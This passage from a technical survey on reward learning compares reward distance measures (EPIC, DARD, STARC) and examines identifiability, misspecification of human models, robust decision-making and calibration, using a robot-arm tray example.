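$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn independently. If shaping adds a bonus for reaching $s'$, it also lowers the average reward for leaving $s'$, and the two effects cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and opposite ones 1. This requires no policy training. One set of comparisons took under two hours, or 17 seconds at lower precision, while a method that searches for the nearest equivalent reward took 31 hours.

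The measured distance between two rewards depends on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except for a large bonus near one out-of-the-way spot in the maze. Its distance from the true reward was 0.02 on transitions from a random policy and below 0.001 on transitions from an expert, but a policy trained on it scored −30.4. Mixing the two sources raised the distance to 0.40, because the combined policy got past the wall and then wandered.

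Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward, even under new dynamics. The limit is proportional to a constant $K$, which is larger when the sample covers the optimal policies' transitions poorly. With uniform sampling over 100 states and 4 actions, the proof shows only that $K$ is at most 40,000. For rewards of size 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a distance of 0.01, the bound on the loss is then 640,000, although the returns of any two policies differ by at most 200. The evidence that EPIC is useful therefore comes mainly from experiments.

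EPIC's averages also include impossible transitions, such as a cup jumping from the floor to the counter. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward may give meaningless values for these transitions because it was never trained on them. It proposes DARD, which averages only over next states that the dynamics allow. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) shows a related problem with recorded data. EPIC's adjustment doesn't remove all of the shaping, but leaves $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(S)] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(S')]$. This remainder is constant, and so doesn't affect the correlation, as long as the averages for every state use the same set of next states. But if each state's average uses only the few next states recorded for it, the remainder varies and equivalent rewards can look different.

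Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, make the distance depend on the dynamics throughout. One version evaluates any fixed policy $\pi$, such as a random one, and uses its values to adjust the reward:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

It then divides each adjusted reward by its size and measures the ordinary distance between the two. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower limits on the worst possible loss, as a share of the range of available returns. EPIC's limit is instead relative to the size of the rewards, which can be large even when all policies earn similar returns.

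In 49,152 comparisons on small random MDPs, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. The distance estimates were much rougher for a simulated arm with continuous states. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the reward's exact opposite. The estimates still ranked the two correctly, so STARC could pick the best of several learned rewards there, but you couldn't tell from the distance alone whether any of them was good enough.

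The next table applies these tests to the learned reward in the tray example.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Return of a retrained policy, tray in place | 9, the best possible |
| Correlation of returns over the three motions | 1.00 |
| EPIC, steps of the three motions only | 0.04 |
| EPIC, any action leading to any state | 0.71 |
| STARC, tray in place | 0 |
| Return of a retrained policy, tray moved | −18, when 4.5 is possible |

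The STARC distance of zero is correct because the two rewards are equivalent while the tray is in place. An engineer who expects the tray to move has to compute the distance with the new dynamics.

### When data determine the reward

More demonstrations with the tray in place can't separate the two rewards, because both predict the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this happens with every soft-optimal expert. For any assignment of values to the states, exactly one reward is consistent with those values and the expert's policy. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 unknowns. The policy gives only 300 independent constraints, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so 100 degrees of freedom remain. A faster algorithm only finds this set of rewards sooner. All of them have the same likelihood,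 so choosing among them requires a prior, a penalty or new data.

An expert with a different discount factor can supply that data. With $\beta = 1$, the log-odds of sliding over lifting are

$$r(\text{slide}) - r(\text{lift}) + \gamma\big(V(\text{tray}) - V(\text{counter})\big).$$

An expert with $\gamma = 0.9$ has log-odds of 4.5 and slides 90 times as often as they lift. Under the true reward, an expert with $\gamma = 0.5$ has log-odds of 2.5 and slides 12 times as often as they lift. Solving the two equations shows that the immediate rewards are equal and the later values differ by 5. The learned reward predicts log-odds of 4.5 for both experts, which is wrong for the expert with $\gamma = 0.5$.

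Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to combinations of two and three experts. For two, write $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ for the transition matrices of action $a$ in the two environments. The data suffice if

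$$(I - \gamma_1 P^1_a)\,u = (I - \gamma_2 P^2_a)\,w \quad \text{for every action } a$$

has no solutions except constant $u$ and $w$. This condition doesn't involve the experts' choices, so an engineer who knows the dynamics can check whether a second environment will help before asking anyone for a demonstration.

Removing the ambiguity this way requires human queries and two experts who want the same thing. The learner also has to know the experts' discount factors, which, as van der Laan and colleagues note, can't be inferred from choices without further assumptions. Without a second expert, assuming that the reward depends only on the state can also be enough, under conditions that Cao and colleagues give. That assumption would rule out the learned reward in the tray example, which gives different amounts for different commands in the same state.

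### When the model of the person is wrong

These results assume that the expert behaves as the model predicts, but Skalse and Abate (2024) emphasise in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people don't. For example, most IRL methods assume a fixed discount factor and indifference to risk, whereas people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future and are often sensitive to risk.

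Some errors are harmless, such as assuming the wrong $\beta$, which changes the scale of the inferred reward but not the ranking of policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares three models by whether the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies when the model is wrong. The perfect-expert model tolerates no misspecification, the action-level Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds, and the soft-optimal model is in between. Suppose a person is careful when the cup is full and careless when it is empty. An action-level learner that assumes a single $\beta$ will misjudge how much each mistake matters, but it will still get the optimal policy right because the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one.

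The soft-optimal model can fail with such a person even if their $\beta$ never varies. Suppose an arm has one motion for setting the cup down on the left, worth 1, and two on the right, each worth 1.3. An action-level Boltzmann person goes left 43% of the time and makes each right-hand motion 29% of the time. A soft-optimal learner infers that the left-hand motion is better by $\log(0.43/0.29)$, about 0.39, when it is actually worse by 0.3. An action-level learner can be wrong too. If the right-hand motions are each worth 0.7, a soft-optimal person goes right 60% of the time because there are two ways to do it, and an action-level learner infers that right is better.

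Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of the error and reach the more pessimistic conclusion that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the reward. For example, if a person choosing between two actions picks left 51% of the time, the inferred reward favours left. If a small flaw in the model changes that figure to 49%, the inferred reward favours right. On a scale-free measure such as STARC, these rewards are opposites. The error may matter to the person even though the choices are almost evenly split, because someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly would behave the same way as someone who is nearly indifferent.

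Learning the reward and the model of the person from the same data doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner that favours simple explanations will always have degenerate solutions available, which fit the behaviour without capturing what the person wants.

### Acting when several rewards fit

An agent may have to act before anyone can collect the data that would settle the question. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the feasible set, the rewards that fit all the demonstrations and comparisons. The designer specifies a loss $L(r,x)$ for making decision $x$ when the true reward is $r$, and the learner chooses the decision with the smallest worst-case loss:

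$$\min_x \max_{r \,\in\, \text{feasible set}} L(r,x).$$

In the tray example, suppose we know that the tray has moved but not which of the two rewards is true. Sliding could lose 22.5 compared with the best action, while lifting could lose at most 4.5, so the arm should lift if it has to commit to one action. If a worst-case loss of 4.5 is too much to risk, the data are not good enough for the decision and the engineer needs more. Methods that pick one reward from the set don't show when more data are needed.

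Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much more return one policy earns than another. In their test, a simulated person called Alice valued three kinds of object on a road and gave the learner six pieces of feedback. Her true preference for keeping right over keeping left was 0.39. The feasible rewards gave values from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. An arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by 1.64. But the range includes zero, so even the robust estimate doesn't establish which side Alice prefers. The method also requires many solver calls. It solves one problem for each end of the range, with 1,200 iterations in this test, and each iteration requires a planning run for every demonstration, though none for comparisons.

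### Calibration and errors in Z

Planning for the worst case ignores how plausible each reward is. A Bayesian agent weighs each reward by its probability, but this works reliably only if the probabilities are accurate. Let $p$ be the probability that the person values the sliding motion itself, as the learned reward implies. After the tray has moved, sliding is worth $9p - 18(1-p)$ on average, which exceeds the 4.5 for lifting only if $p$ is above 83%. If the agent reports 95% in cases where it is right 70% of the time, it will slide and earn 0.9 on average instead of 4.5.

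An inaccurate partition function can cause this kind of overconfidence, because the error compounds with every demonstration. Suppose each demonstration multiplies the odds of the true reward over a false one by 1.1. After 50 demonstrations, the true reward should be 117 times as probable as the false one, which gives it a probability of 99%. If the estimated ratio of the two partition functions is off by 20% in the wrong direction, each demonstration instead multiplies the odds by $1.1/1.2$. After 50, the false reward is 77 times as probable, and the true one has a probability of 1%. More demonstrations concentrate the posterior further on the false reward, so its width doesn't reveal the error.

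Simulation can detect such errors. The researcher draws rewards from the prior, generates demonstrations for each, and counts how often the 90% intervals contain the true reward, as Bajgar and colleagues did on small grids. Because the simulated people follow the assumed model, good calibration in this test is not evidence that the model is correctly specified. Testing for misspecification requires real people with known goals, such as Hoegerman and Losey's participants.

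### A cost sheet

An efficiency claim means little unless the methods reach similar quality on these tests and the comparison counts every resource they use. The last column lists some that are easy to miss.

| Cost | What to report | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Solver calls | Full and partial runs, with the length of each | Runs for rejected rewards, and the final run that produces a policy |
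| Environment steps | Steps during inference and retraining | Steps that someone took earlier to collect an "offline" dataset |
| Human answers | Demonstrations, comparisons and labels, with the time each takes | Answers from a simulator that a person would have to give in practice |
| Wall-clock time | Time to reach a stated quality, with the hardware | Training that stops after a fixed number of steps, whatever the quality |
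| Advance training | Its full cost, and how many problems share it | Training a feature network before fast sampling begins |

Adding these quantities into one total would hide differences that matter to a particular user. The cup engineer could avoid 18 million environment steps by collecting 45 more demonstrations, which would take a person 45 minutes. In a simulator that runs 10,000 steps per second, this would save 30 minutes of computing, which is hardly worth the person's time. On a real arm that takes 20 steps per second, it would save 250 hours.
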